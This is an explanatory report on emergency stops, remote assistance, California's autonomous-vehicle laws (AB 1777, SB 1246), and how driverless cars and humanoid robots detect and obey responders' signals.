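Small delivery vehicles that use the road have some of the same signals as cars. When self-driving is off, Nuro's vehicle stops, disables its motor, locks its brakes and turns on its hazard lights, according to a guide from the Texas A&M Transportation Institute. It may also have a fluorescent orange triangle on the back. The guide gives no way to check whether self-driving is off on Clevon's delivery vehicle, which also has no one on board.

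The guide has even less on pavement robots. It names three operators, Avride, Kiwibot and Starship, and says the robots usually travel at no more than four or five miles per hour. It doesn't describe their colors or lights, or how to tell whether one is switched on. The omission is understandable in a guide for emergency crews, since such a small robot can't block a highway, but bystanders have no guide of their own.

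ISO has started a series of documents, ISO 4448, on these machines, which it calls "public-area mobile robots". The first part, from 2024, is a technical report with an overview. ISO's technical reports don't set requirements, so this one can't make Starship and Kiwibot use the same light to show that a robot is about to turn.

On a pavement, showing what a robot will do next probably matters more than showing its current status. Pavements have no lanes, so people need to know which side the robot will pass on before they meet it. A light near knee height is easy to miss in a crowd, and blind pedestrians need a sound.

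Walking robots need power to balance even when standing still, so one that is waiting for instructions looks the same from the outside as one that is about to take a step. The most useful signal for a stranger would show whether the motors have power, with a separate warning before the robot sits down or switches off, because it could fall on someone standing too close.

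## Stopping the machine and keeping it stopped

Factories have had a standard emergency stop for decades, and people who work near machinery learn to look for the red button. Driverless cars and robots have no emergency stop as uniform. Many factory machines stop in an emergency by cutting the power, but doing this to a walking robot can make it fall on someone.

### The red button in a factory

An emergency stop halts a machine at once and keeps it halted until someone deliberately resets it. The current edition of the international standard, ISO 13850 (*Safety of machinery*, 2015), requires that a single human action trigger the stop. The stop must work at all times and override every other function, but it must not interfere with protective functions such as the release of a trapped person.

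Resetting the button must not restart the machine; someone has to restart it separately. This protects a worker whose arm is still in a press when a colleague on the other side sees nothing wrong and resets the button. The standard's second edition, ISO (2006), made manual resetting compulsory and required a mechanical latch that keeps the stop engaged after the person lets go of the button.

The emergency stop button is red, and any background immediately around it should be yellow. In Compliance Magazine quotes American and international standards that agree on these colors, and the American one reserves the combination for emergency stops. The international standard advises against putting words on the button, so people don't have to know the local language to recognize it. It also requires buttons to be within easy reach of the operator and "others who could need to actuate them".

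ISO also requires designers to make the stop safe enough that a person deciding whether to press it doesn't have to consider the effects. This rule would be especially useful to outsiders, because a passer-by can't work out what an unfamiliar machine will do when it stops, so its designers have to work that out in advance.

The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 has three categories of stop, which Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarizes:

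- Category 0 cuts the power to the motors immediately.
- Category 1 keeps the power on until the machine has stopped, then cuts it.
- Category 2 stops the machine under control and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on the machine's risks. Category 0 gives up control of how the machine comes to rest, so it is not always the safest choice. According to *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022), an industrial robot arm can leave its programmed path during such a stop, because each joint brakes as fast as possible.

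### Stopping a Waymo taxi

Waymo lists four conditions that each prevent its Jaguar from driving itself: an open door, a deployed airbag, the car being in Park, and an applied parking brake. A person standing beside the car can bring about only the first, by opening a door. The gear control, parking brake switch and start-stop button don't respond until Waymo's staff authorize manual mode, normally over the phone.

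An officer can check whether the car is already in Park by looking from the driver's side for a red "P" on the gear control. Flashing hazard lights don't show that the car will stay stopped, because they flash when it has pulled over or has been standing for a while, as well as when the parking brake is on.

An open door has some of the qualities of a good emergency stop, since it takes one action and doesn't depend on anyone answering a call. But the stop doesn't latch, so the car may be free to move again if a passenger or passer-by shuts the door. This is presumably why Waymo tells responders to keep one open. A door also has no red and yellow marking to show that it can be used as a stop control.

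Waymo's staff can unlock the doors remotely, so responders may not have to break a window. The company recommends asking for this only if there is time and no sign of smoke, fire or a battery heating up.

Cutting the 12-volt supply is a more lasting stop, but the car needs that supply to shift into or out of Park and to apply or release the parking brake. Once it is cut, the car could be stuck in Park, or out of Park and able to roll. Waymo advises chocking the wheels in any case. A firefighter who wants the car moved away from a hydrant should therefore not cut the supply unless the car is dangerous where it is.

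### Bumping a car that won't stop

Opening a door does not help when the car is still moving. The Texas Department of Transportation has a procedure for driverless vehicles that ignore people's commands and endanger responders or the public. It is mainly for police officers and secondarily for firefighters.

Officers first turn on their lights and sirens, which the vehicle should detect. If the danger is not immediate, they or their dispatcher ask the operator to disengage the self-driving system. Meanwhile, they try to box the vehicle in with their own and keep everyone away from it.

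If the danger is immediate and responders can't block the vehicle, they bump it with the bumper or push bar of a patrol car, because a level 4 vehicle is supposed to stop after any collision or damage. If it is about to hit a pedestrian and no other vehicle can get there, responders make contact with it "by any means available". The San Francisco firefighter who smashed a car's window to stop it had already improvised something similar.

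Deliberately hitting a taxi that may have passengers in it is a crude but reasonable last resort for stopping it, since the officer needs no special equipment and doesn't have to know who made the vehicle. Waymo says its cars brake to a full stop and alert the company's staff after detecting a collision, which also supports the idea.

However, the bump doesn't ensure that the vehicle will stay stopped. Airbag deployment disables the Jaguar's electric drive, but a gentle bump is unlikely to trigger it. Without it, whether the vehicle stays stopped depends on its software. Under the Texas procedure, responders tell the tow truck driver that self-driving is disabled. They should get the operator to confirm this first, because the bump alone may not have disabled it.

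### The Cruise car that moved again

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi stopped, then started moving again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet (about 6 meters), according to the California State Assembly. California's DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging.

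The following month, Cruise recalled its software because, after some crashes, it could make a car pull over when it should have stayed still. Pulling over is normally sensible after a minor collision because it clears the lane. But with a person under the car, the only safe response was to stay still until someone had checked underneath.

A factory-style latch would have prevented the second movement. After a collision, the car could stay stopped until a person had checked, on the spot or through its cameras, that nobody was underneath or touching it. Some cars would block a lane after trivial bumps, but that seems acceptable. The latch would have to engage automatically, because a bystander may have very little time to react before the car moves again.

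In other places, stopping can itself be dangerous. A study cited by the California State Assembly found that 58% of the driverless car crashes reported to the state from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. That doesn't show that the cars braked wrongly, since people also rear-end cars with human drivers. But after several such collisions, NHTSA investigated Cruise over inappropriate hard braking. It closed the case in August 2024, after the company recalled software to fix the problem.

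California also requires companies to report whether an immobilized vehicle stopped on rail tracks, where an immediate stop is especially dangerous. A stop command there should let the car clear the tracks first, even if the person giving the command hasn't noticed them. This would be consistent with the reasoning behind ISO's standard, which requires machines to stop "in an appropriate manner" that creates no additional hazards.

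### Robots that need power to stand

Safety standards for machinery generally assume that a machine is harmless once it has no power, but a walking robot collapses without power. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, call this mismatch the "fail-passive gap". They work for Siemens, which makes industrial safety equipment, and they examined how far existing equipment could close the gap.

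The test robot, a Unitree G1 humanoid, moved small cubes between two workstations in an area of 3 by 1.5 meters. If somebody broke a curtain of light beams across the open side or pressed an emergency stop, a safety controller sent the robot a wireless command to stand still. The robot could not move again until someone had cleared the opening or released the button, and then acknowledged the stop on a control panel. The design also made the robot stand still if it lost the connection.

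The button, light curtain and safety controller were of types that can meet the strictest safety ratings. But the robot's own computer, which had to receive the stop command and keep the robot balanced, was not safety-rated. If someone presses the button because of a fault in the balancing software, it may not help.

Ding and colleagues tentatively compare their stop to category 1, but note that its proper classification depends on whether and when the robot cuts its power. While the robot stays powered to keep its balance, the stop looks more like category 2, which isn't acceptable for an emergency stop. Standing still on command may be the safest thing a humanoid can do without qualifying as an emergency stop under the standard.

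Sometimes the robot can't stop on its feet. Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* that when a humanoid is running or turning sharply, trying to stay upright can be worse than a controlled fall. They trained a controller to choose between the two using two estimates: the probability that the robot can come to rest standing, and a danger score based on how low and tilted its body is and whether it is still moving.

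The controller tries to stop upright only if all its latest readings have a probability of at least 0.90 and a danger score of −0.34 or lower. Otherwise, the motors only resist the movement of the joints, which softens the fall. Requiring both estimates to meet their thresholds makes the controller less likely to attempt a stop that ends in an uncontrolled fall.

Long and colleagues tested the stopping part on a simulated Unitree G1, starting it from postures and movements in recordings of people. The robot came to a stable stand in 96.4% of 179,650 cases. It succeeded more than 94% of the time at speeds below 2 meters per second, but could recover only up to around 2 to 3 meters per second, roughly a jogging pace. These are good results for such varied starting positions, but the overall rate still means about one failure in 28 attempts, which no factory would accept from an emergency stop.

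Another approach is to let the robot move only in ways that it can safely stop. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) defines a "safe-stoppable envelope", the set of states from which the robot can reliably reach a stable stance with both feet on the ground. Near the public, the robot would probably have to walk slowly to stay inside this envelope, even if it can run.

ISO is drafting safety requirements for robots that balance actively, but in mid-2026 the draft was still at the committee stage and covered only industrial robots, so it wouldn't determine where to put a stop button on a humanoid in a shopping center. A button on the robot's body is poorly placed because the person pressing it has to stand where the robot may fall.

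### Buttons that any passer-by can press

A small wheeled delivery robot is an easier case because it stays upright without power and moves at walking pace. Since April 1, 2023, Japan has required remotely operated robots of this kind to have an emergency stop button. People must be able to work the button easily from both the front and the rear, according to *令和４年改正道路交通法（遠隔操作型小型車の交通方法等）の概要*, a summary from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry.

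The rules require the button to contrast strongly with its surroundings in brightness, hue or saturation. This allows more variation than red on yellow, but the button should still be easy to spot. Any passer-by can reach it, since it is on the outside of a robot that travels along the pavement.

Operators must tell the prefectural public safety commission where the stop button is, what model the robot is and where it will travel. Japan makes the button accessible to everyone and gives the police explicit authority to stop or move a robot to prevent danger. This division is sensible because moving a machine usually takes more judgment than stopping it.

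These robots must give way to pedestrians. METI's *自動配送ロボット等の制度整備の検討状況について*, which outlines the plans for the law, gives a top speed of 6 kilometers per hour and a maximum size of 120 by 70 by 120 centimeters. If a child presses the button for fun, the parcel usually arrives late and the stopped robot blocks part of the pavement. The balance of risks could change with larger machines, and in July 2024 METI set up a working group on robots with "higher delivery capability".

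The European Union's machinery regulation (2026) doesn't guarantee pedestrians a similar button. It requires a latching emergency stop on most machinery, but its stopping rules don't apply to the travelling function of mobile machines. An autonomous machine must instead work inside a protected zone, detect people and obstacles nearby, or do both if the risks require it.

Where remote supervision is relevant, the regulation also requires that a supervisor be able to stop the machine remotely and that the machine not operate when supervision is inactive. The exemption for travelling makes sense when a driver can brake, but it is harder to defend for a driverless machine, because the person in its path may see a problem that both the sensors and the supervisor have missed.

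### Traffic cones and trapped passengers

One objection to public stop buttons is that people will misuse them. The California State Assembly recounts that in 2023, activists immobilized driverless cars by placing traffic cones on the hoods, as a protest and not because there was an emergency.

But the cone also shows that leaving off a stop button doesn't prevent this sort of misuse. The cone worked much like an emergency stop, because one simple action could halt the car and keep it halted. The cars had an accidental public stop control, known mostly to people who wanted to cause trouble. Somebody trying to protect an injured cyclist would probably not have thought to look for a cone.

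Blocking a car is more serious when someone is inside. In San Francisco in 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo taxi and pestered the woman in it for her phone number. A rider can't take over the driving to get away, and a robotaxi that reliably avoids hitting people stays stuck while they block it.

A latching button could make this worse. A man who stops a car by standing in front of it has to stay there, but if he could press a button, he would be free to walk round to the passenger's door. Locked doors give the rider some protection, which is a good reason not to make opening a door the only way outsiders can stop the car.

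Letting the rider cancel the stop would solve that problem, but the person outside may have pressed the button because a child was under the car. Although firefighters in a lift control it from inside, a taxi passenger can't see what is beneath the wheels. It seems better for the button to alert remote staff at once, and for them to check the cameras and talk to the rider before releasing the car. If they can't see whether the way is clear, the car should stay still while they send help.

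### Who should be able to stop it

A stop that only officials can use will attract fewer pranks, but officials are often not there when something goes wrong. The machine also has to establish that the person is an official, which takes time. Opening the stop to everyone does less overall harm if:

extra useful stops × harm that each prevents > extra false stops × harm that each causes

Nobody has published the rates needed to work this out for a real fleet, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a fleet has 20 emergencies a year in which a prompt stop would prevent harm. If only officials can use the stop, it is used in time in 4 of them. If anyone can use it, that rises to 14, but false stops also rise from 10 to 510 a year.

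The table applies these counts to three kinds of machine. Harm is in arbitrary units, where a missed emergency involving a car counts as 100.

| Illustrative figures | Pavement robot | Taxi standing still | Taxi on a fast road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from each missed emergency | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Harm from each false stop | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
| Total harm, officials only | 322 | 1,610 | 1,650 |
| Total harm, open to everyone | 222 | 1,110 | 3,150 |

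When the taxi is standing still, the restricted stop causes 16 × 100 + 10 × 1 = 1,610 units of harm, and the open one causes 6 × 100 + 510 × 1 = 1,110. The open stop adds 10 useful stops and 500 false ones, so it causes less harm overall whenever a false stop does less than a fiftieth of the harm of a missed emergency. On the fast road, a false stop does a twentieth of that harm because other vehicles may run into the taxi, so the restricted stop is better.

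Nobody can reach a button on the side of a taxi travelling at speed, so that column matters mainly for stops that work from a distance, such as a phone app. Those stops should probably be for officials only. People can use a button on the bodywork only when the car is stationary or crawling, which is also when a false stop tends to do the least damage.

The result depends heavily on how much people misuse the button. If letting everyone use it added more than 1,000 false stops a year instead of 500, the restricted stop would also be better for the stationary taxi. Averages can also hide rare disasters, such as a false stop that leaves a rider with an attacker. The case for an open button is therefore much stronger if remote staff can quickly release a car that someone stopped maliciously.

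California's new immobilization reports could supply part of the missing evidence, but the required details don't include whether a person stopped the vehicle on purpose, or why. Adding those details would give regulators a first estimate of how often people misuse the existing ways of stopping a car. A trial of outside stop buttons on part of a fleet could then show how many useful and false stops the buttons add.

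## Reaching a person in charge, moving the vehicle and clearing an area

A stopped driverless car may still be in the way. Moving it usually starts with a call to the company, because on many of these vehicles only remote staff can release the controls.

### A call from start to finish

Suppose a police officer finds an empty Waymo Jaguar blocking a hospital's ambulance entrance. The officer can phone the company's hotline, or scan the QR code next to either side mirror to reach the same staff. If the officer gets into the car and presses any disengage button on the steering wheel, this makes Waymo's staff call the car, unless they already have.

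Waymo divides the work among three teams. Remote Assistance helps the cars with ordinary driving problems and hands over when first responders get involved. Event Response talks to the officer, confirms that the car will stay stopped and explains how to take control of it. Roadside Assistance goes to the scene and can move the car.

The call should go roughly like this:

1. The officer gives a name and agency, and identifies the car by its license plate, vehicle number or location.
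2. The officer asks for manual mode. Waymo's staff may ask for proof of identity before they authorize it.
3. The officer confirms manual mode by trying to change gear.
4. With the car switched on, the officer presses the brake pedal, pulls out the parking brake switch beside the steering wheel and drives the car out of the way.

An officer who would rather not drive the car can wait for the roadside crew or call a tow truck. Waymo recommends a flatbed, because towing the car with any wheels on the road can seriously damage it. The key must stay inside and the electrical system must be on, which is another reason not to cut the 12-volt supply if somebody needs to move the car.

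All this might take a few minutes, but can take much longer. In August 2025, a driverless car got stuck near a grass fire outside Redwood City, California. A Highway Patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into it and move it, according to *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the Office of Senator Dave Cortese.

The identity check is reasonable, since anyone can claim to be a police officer on the phone and the company would be letting the caller drive a car. But Waymo's guide doesn't explain what counts as proof, so an officer may have to find out during an emergency. The check should also depend on the request: staff could keep a car still for any caller and check identity only when the caller wants to drive it.

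### Moving a car that has no steering wheel

People can't use manual mode to drive a vehicle that has no steering controls. The remote staff have to move the car themselves or release its wheels so that people can push or tow it.

Current California law requires a company's remote staff to be able to immobilize a vehicle, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that when a vehicle without manual controls gets stuck in a traffic lane, the human who intervenes is a remote driver. A company that has only remote assistants may be unable to help if the software has failed.

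Each of these methods needs a working connection. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies to monitor the connection continuously, use a redundant network and describe what the vehicle will do if the connection fails. A car with a steering wheel also depends on the connection if only remote staff can authorize manual mode. Once they have authorized it, the officer can drive away even if the connection drops, whereas a remotely driven car would have to stop again.

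The simplest way to move the car is to put it in neutral and push it. A few firefighters can push a small car along a flat street, but not up one of San Francisco's hills. On a downward slope, they would need some way to stop it. Tow trucks can move cars that can't be pushed, if they can reach them.

### What the 30-second rule covers

Since July 1, 2026, a 2024 California law, AB 1777, has required companies with driverless vehicles on the state's roads to provide a free emergency phone line for officials whenever the vehicles are out. The law's text, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), requires a human to answer within 30 seconds. That person must have "situational awareness" of all the company's vehicles on public roads, so a receptionist who takes a message would not satisfy the rule.

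Every car must also have a two-way voice link that lets a nearby official reach a remote operator within 30 seconds of asking, so the official doesn't need to find a phone number or explain which car it is. Police and firefighters must have access to any manual override in the vehicle, and the company must train them to use it.

Trucks of 10,001 pounds or more are exempt from the requirements for a voice link and override access, but not from the requirement for a phone line. For people at the roadside, the exemption is hard to justify, because a stopped truck blocks more of the road than a car and fewer officers will know how to drive it. The DMV can write separate rules for trucks.

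The time limit covers only the wait for an answer. A company that answered in 20 seconds and then took half an hour to work out how to move the car would still meet it. The statute doesn't require companies to publish their pickup times, but the DMV can renew or expand a permit only if the company certifies that it complies.

The law also guarantees bystanders nothing. A pedestrian who sees a car stopped on someone's foot can try the voice link, if there is an obvious way to use it, but the rule doesn't require the company to answer them within 30 seconds. By contrast, anyone may call the number on the railroads' blue signs.

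### Why a hotline fails when the whole fleet does

The 30-second limit is fairly easy to meet when cars break down one at a time. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars in a city and four people on duty. Officials call its hotline six times an hour and each call takes ten minutes on average, so each hour's calls are an hour's work for one person.

If the calls are independent, all four people will be busy only about 2% of the time. Erlang C, the usual formula for call centers, gives a chance of just under 2% that a caller will wait more than 30 seconds. The company could reasonably tell a regulator that its line has plenty of spare capacity.

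If a power cut or a faulty software update stops cars all over the city, officials might make 120 calls in an hour. At ten minutes per call, four people can finish only 24 of them in that hour, leaving 96. An officer who calls half an hour after the failure will have 48 unfinished calls ahead and wait nearly two hours.

| Illustrative figures | Ordinary hour, 4 staff | Fleet failure, 4 staff | Fleet failure, 8 staff | Fleet failure, 20 staff |
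|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls arriving in the hour | 6 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Calls the staff can handle in an hour | 24 | 24 | 48 | 120 |
| Backlog after an hour | Usually none | 96 | 72 | None, if calls are evenly spaced |

Doubling the staff still leaves a backlog of 72 calls. The company would need 20 people to keep up, and on an ordinary day they would spend only 5% of their time on calls. No company will want to pay for that, so the number of staff on a normal shift is a poor guide to how well the line will work in a crisis.

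The small team was adequate only because the failures were independent. Cars that use the same software, maps and mobile network can all fail for the same reason, and a larger fleet then produces more calls at once. Something similar happened during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, when one dispatcher who called Waymo was on hold for 53 minutes, according to the California State Assembly.

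Most of the calls would be unnecessary if the company gave the city's dispatchers a live map of its stopped cars. One conversation could then deal with 40 cars. Three conversations, even at half an hour each, would take 90 minutes of staff time instead of 1,200.

The cars would still need moving. If ten roadside workers can each clear two cars an hour, 120 cars will take six hours. The company would have to decide which cars to move first, but dispatchers know which streets the ambulances need.

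### Who the remote staff are

Companies have disclosed rather little about their remote staff. Senator Markey's 2026 inquiry into seven of them also found that they differed in where they based these workers, what qualifications they required and how much connection delay they accepted. Markey thought remote assistance might be an important backup and didn't consider it unsafe in itself, but he asked NHTSA to investigate.

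Some of Waymo's remote staff work in the Philippines, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026). Critics worry about slower connections and staff who don't know California's traffic laws.

How much the delay matters depends on the job. A car at 25 miles per hour travels about 5.6 meters in half a second, so a remote driver with that much delay could brake too late for a pedestrian. An assistant who approves a detour for a stationary car can easily tolerate the same delay. For an officer on the phone, the time it takes somebody to answer matters far more than a half-second delay.

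California now collects some of the missing information. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company that wants to run cars without a driver to describe its remote staff's training, the data they see, and the average and maximum delays in the connection. The company must also describe how it tests its plans for responding to incidents, for example with simulations or dry runs.

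Remote staff need a driver's license, at least three years of licensed driving experience and no negligent-operator points on their record. The DMV has told legislators that a foreign license is acceptable. Remote drivers of heavy trucks must follow the federal limits on working hours, but remote drivers of cars have no such limit. California's taxi drivers, by contrast, must take a six-hour break after 12 hours of driving. The lack of a limit for remote car drivers is odd, since they can get just as tired as drivers inside a car.

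None of these rules sets a minimum number of staff, so the public doesn't know how many people could answer the phone if a large part of a fleet stopped.

### Ordering vehicles out of an area

Since July 2026, officials in California have been able to send a company an emergency geofencing directive, which orders its vehicles to leave or avoid a marked area. This is a better way to clear the streets around a gas leak than calling about each car.

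The procedure starts before any emergency, when an agency tells the company that it wants to use these directives. The company then has 30 business days, or about six weeks, to provide everything the agency needs to send them. A fire department that first asks during a big fire may therefore have no working contact.

In an emergency, dispatchers, police officers and other first responders may all issue directives. The official sends the location and says how long the restriction should last, and can extend the time later. The location can be a street address, an intersection, coordinates or any other customary description. The law allows any "commonly available communication methods", which presumably include phone calls, texts and emails.

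For the gas leak, a dispatcher might write, "Stay at least 300 meters from Fifth and Main until 4 p.m." The company's staff would mark that area on the fleet's map, and the software would plan routes around it. Cars already inside would have to leave. The dispatcher should give a distance because an intersection alone doesn't define an area, and the law doesn't set a standard radius.

The company has two minutes from receiving the message to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area, though the cars may take longer to get out. At 25 miles per hour, a car can travel about 1.3 kilometers in two minutes, so one that was well outside the area when the dispatcher sent the message could be in the middle of it before the company passed on the order.

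After commenters objected that its proposed definition went further than the statute, the California DMV changed it to say, as the law does, that a company "must issue direction to its fleet". In its public announcement, the DMV put the duty more strongly, saying that cars inside the zone must exit and no others may enter. A company whose cars violate the restriction may lose its permit or have limits placed on it, depending on the circumstances.

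The weaker wording is probably more realistic, because a car boxed in by fire engines can't leave within two minutes. But officials shouldn't take a directive as proof that the area is empty. They may also want a car inside the zone to stay where it is, for example if it would have to drive over a fire hose to leave. "Leave or avoid" doesn't cover that case, so somebody would have to phone the company.

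Directives also go to one company at a time. If four companies run cars in a neighborhood, a dispatcher may have to send four messages while handling the emergency. A shared address for geofencing directives would work like the single phone number at a shared rail crossing, and officials would not need to know which companies are in town.

### On-site help under SB 1246

California law does not yet require companies to send anyone to the scene when their vehicles crash or block a road (Conklin, *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, League of California Cities, 2026). SB 1246, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, will change that when it takes effect on July 1, 2028 (SFCTA, *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

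The law requires a company to send a "local incident technician" immediately if an official or a 911 center asks for one, or if the company learns that its vehicle is blocking traffic or needs on-site help. The technician must have the authority and ability to move the vehicle or tow it. The law sets no arrival time, but the DMV must publish guidelines by July 2028 that consider distance, traffic, the severity of the incident and the size of the local fleet.

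For commercial vehicles without manual controls, remote staff must be able to put the vehicle in neutral, make it move as an official directs, or turn it off and keep it still until an official says otherwise. The third option is similar to the latch on a factory emergency stop. The word "or" leaves some doubt about whether a company must offer all three, as it does in the rule on interaction plans. If remote staff can't get the vehicle moved, the company must send a technician or a tow truck, whichever the official requests.

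A city or county can sue for up to $5,000 for each failure to dispatch technicians or report fleet failures as required. The penalty rises to as much as $10,000 for each vehicle that obstructs emergency work for more than 30 minutes. Officers could already issue a notice of noncompliance for a traffic violation, but that notice has no set penalty.

The 30 minutes start when an official requests a technician. If a firefighter spends 20 minutes on the phone before asking for one, the company has 50 minutes from the start of the call. Officials should ask for a technician as soon as the call begins and write down the time, even if they hope to cancel the request.

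A court may also consider circumstances beyond the company's control. That is fair when a storm has closed the roads, but it could weaken the penalty in a citywide blackout, when cities will most want to use it. The company can't prevent a blackout, but it does decide how its cars behave at unlit traffic signals.

In a fleet failure, SB 1246 also requires the company to immediately tell local authorities, including dispatchers, where the affected vehicles are and what state they are in. The company must have enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions its own planning identifies, and enough remote staff to respond immediately to every call, unless a wider telecommunications failure cuts off its vehicles. It must also acknowledge a geofencing directive within two minutes, so the dispatcher at least knows the directive arrived.

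### What the earlier versions would have required

Senator Dave Cortese's bill was much stricter in March 2026.

| Subject | March 2026 version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Number of remote staff | At least one for every three passenger vehicles | No ratio |
| Who must be in the United States | Remote assistants, remote drivers and technicians | Remote drivers only |
| Arrival of a technician | Within 10 minutes | Immediate dispatch, with arrival guidelines from the DMV |
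| Manual control | An emergency steering wheel in every driverless commercial vehicle | Remote control functions for vehicles without manual controls |
| Time limit for clearing a blocked lane | 5 minutes if the vehicle is drivable, otherwise 30 | None |
| Penalty for obstructing emergency work | $10,000 per vehicle, with no grace period | Up to $10,000 per vehicle, after 30 minutes |

The Service Employees International Union in California sponsored the bill, and firefighters' and police groups supported it. They argued that companies had left emergency crews to deal with stalled cars. Industry opponents said the 10-minute limit was impossible to meet, citing a highway with more than 60 miles between exits. The gap appears to be only about 28 miles, because the exits are numbers 50 and 78 on Interstate 40 and California numbers its exits by the mile. A technician still could not drive that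 far in 10 minutes.

Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that the staffing ratio treated remote drivers and assistants alike and ignored how often the cars request help. Waymo's figures for California support the second objection. Its remote assistance stops there averaged about 73 an hour in the third quarter of 2026. If each took five minutes, about six people would be busy on average, whereas the ratio would have required more than 300 for a fleet of 1,000 cars.

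A staff that large could easily have handled the 120 calls in the queue example, so the ratio addressed a real problem. A regulator could get much the same protection for less money by staging a mock fleet failure and timing how long callers wait. Companies could then meet the standard with extra staff, live maps or software that needs less help.

Dropping the steering wheel requirement was a greater loss for officials. An officer could have unfolded and used the wheel without a phone signal or a person at the other end, and every remote function in the final law needs both. But the requirement would have forced companies to redesign vehicles such as the Cybercab, and it conflicted with the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress that would specifically allow some vehicles to have no manual controls. A physical release that put the vehicle in neutral might have been a workable compromise.

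By June, the bill no longer included the ratio and let companies choose between a manual override and remote access to neutral. The California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) still criticized the bill for allowing outside contractors to supply technicians only if they employed at least 50. The committee called this minimum "seemingly arbitrary" because a small tow company might be closer to the car. The final law also lets contractors use tow operators that already work with the Highway Patrol or local agencies.

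The committee also warned that the definition of a fleetwide emergency was so broad that a fault in a few cars could flood dispatchers with notices. Legislators narrowed the definition to failures likely to affect a "substantial number" of a company's vehicles in one local area. They didn't specify a number, so it would help if dispatchers and companies agreed on one before July 2028.

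## How agents recognize and obey people at the scene

A geofencing directive goes to a company's office, but an officer in the street relies mainly on a siren, cones and hand signals. Human drivers already understand these signals. If driverless cars understood them equally well, officials could direct any make of car without a hotline or an interaction plan, and bystanders could do the same to some extent.

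### Detecting sirens, lights and cones

Waymo says its cars identify first responders, emergency vehicles and temporary traffic devices by their appearance and by features such as sirens and emergency lights. Its guide doesn't explain how the cars detect these, but the usual methods are fairly simple in outline.

Software can pick out a siren by its changing pitch, then estimate its direction by comparing when the sound reaches different microphones. Suppose two microphones are 1 meter apart across a car's roof, and the sound reaches the right one 1.5 milliseconds before the left. Sound travels about 343 meters per second, so it went about 0.51 meters farther to reach the left microphone. If θ is the angle between straight ahead and the siren, then sin θ = 0.51 ÷ 1, so the siren is about 31 degrees to the right. A siren behind the car, 31 degrees to the right of straight back, would give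 the same delay, so the car needs at least one more microphone to tell front from back. Echoes off tall buildings can also make a siren seem to come from the wrong street.

Software detects emergency lights in camera images by their color and flashing. It compares several images because the lamp may be dark in any one of them. A car needs both cameras and microphones, because a microphone may pick up a siren around a corner, out of the cameras' view, but a parked fire engine often has its lights on and its siren off.

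A self-driving car uses cameras to recognize cones by their shape and color, and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, to locate them. Working out what the cones mean is harder, because a row of them closes a lane but a single cone may have fallen off a truck. Flares are bright but small, and at a distance the car could mistake one for another kind of light. Drivers know that tape across a street means the street is closed, but tape is probably the hardest of these for a car to detect, because it is so thin that few laser pulses hit it.

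### Yielding, pulling over and turning back

Once the car has detected a signal, the right response depends on the scene.

| What the car detects | What it should usually do | When that would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance approaching from behind with its siren on | Make way, then continue once it has passed | The car would stop in the only gap the ambulance can use |
| Police car that stays behind with its lights flashing | Pull over somewhere safe and stay there | The officer wants it to clear the road first |
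| Fire engine parked ahead with its lights on | Pass slowly if a lane is open, otherwise turn back | A hose lies across the open lane |
| Cones, flares or tape across the road | Stop short and turn back | An officer is waving traffic through |
| Officer's hand signal | Follow it, even against a traffic light | The signal is for another vehicle |

An ambulance crew that wants to pass a Waymo car and a police officer who wants to stop it both come up behind it with flashing lights. The car should pull over for either when it finds a safe place. In a traffic stop, it should then stay still until the stop is over. Waymo's staff can roll down the windows, talk to the officer and confirm that the car may drive on. This design is sensible because the car doesn't have to guess straight away whether the officer wants to pass or to stop it.

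Waymo also says its cars yield "as appropriate" to emergency vehicles and respond to "customary" instructions from first responders. Those terms don't specify what a car should do in the hardest cases, such as when a fire engine is blocking the street. The car should turn back while it still has room, because once other cars have stopped behind it, it may be stuck there, in the way.

### Reading a traffic officer's arms

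*What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of road-scene datasets, points out that a police officer's instructions take priority over everything else on the road. So a car that reads every traffic light correctly can still do the wrong thing if it misses the officer in the junction.

Li, Gao and Fu (2026), in *RSC-GestureNet*, tested software on the eight standard gestures of Chinese traffic police, which include "stop," "slow down" and "pull over". It works in four steps:

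1. It locates 17 points on the officer's body in each video frame and estimates how reliable each one is.
2. It gives less weight to unreliable points. This matters most for wrists and elbows, which carry most of the meaning.
3. It examines the latest 32 frames, or about two seconds of video, without using any later ones.
4. It reports a command or "no gesture", or withholds its answer if it isn't confident enough.

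The software was right for 93.3% of the 16,758 short clips in the test. That is less impressive than it sounds, because 57% of the clips contained no gesture, so a program that always answered "no gesture" would have been right 57% of the time.

"Stop" had the worst overall score of the eight commands. The software recognized 91% of the "stop" clips, but only 81% of its "stop" reports were correct. The rest would have made a car stop for no reason. It classified nearly all the "stop" clips it missed as "no gesture". For a stationary car, this is better than confusing "stop" with a command to move, as Li and colleagues say, but an approaching car that detects no gesture will follow the traffic light, which may be green.

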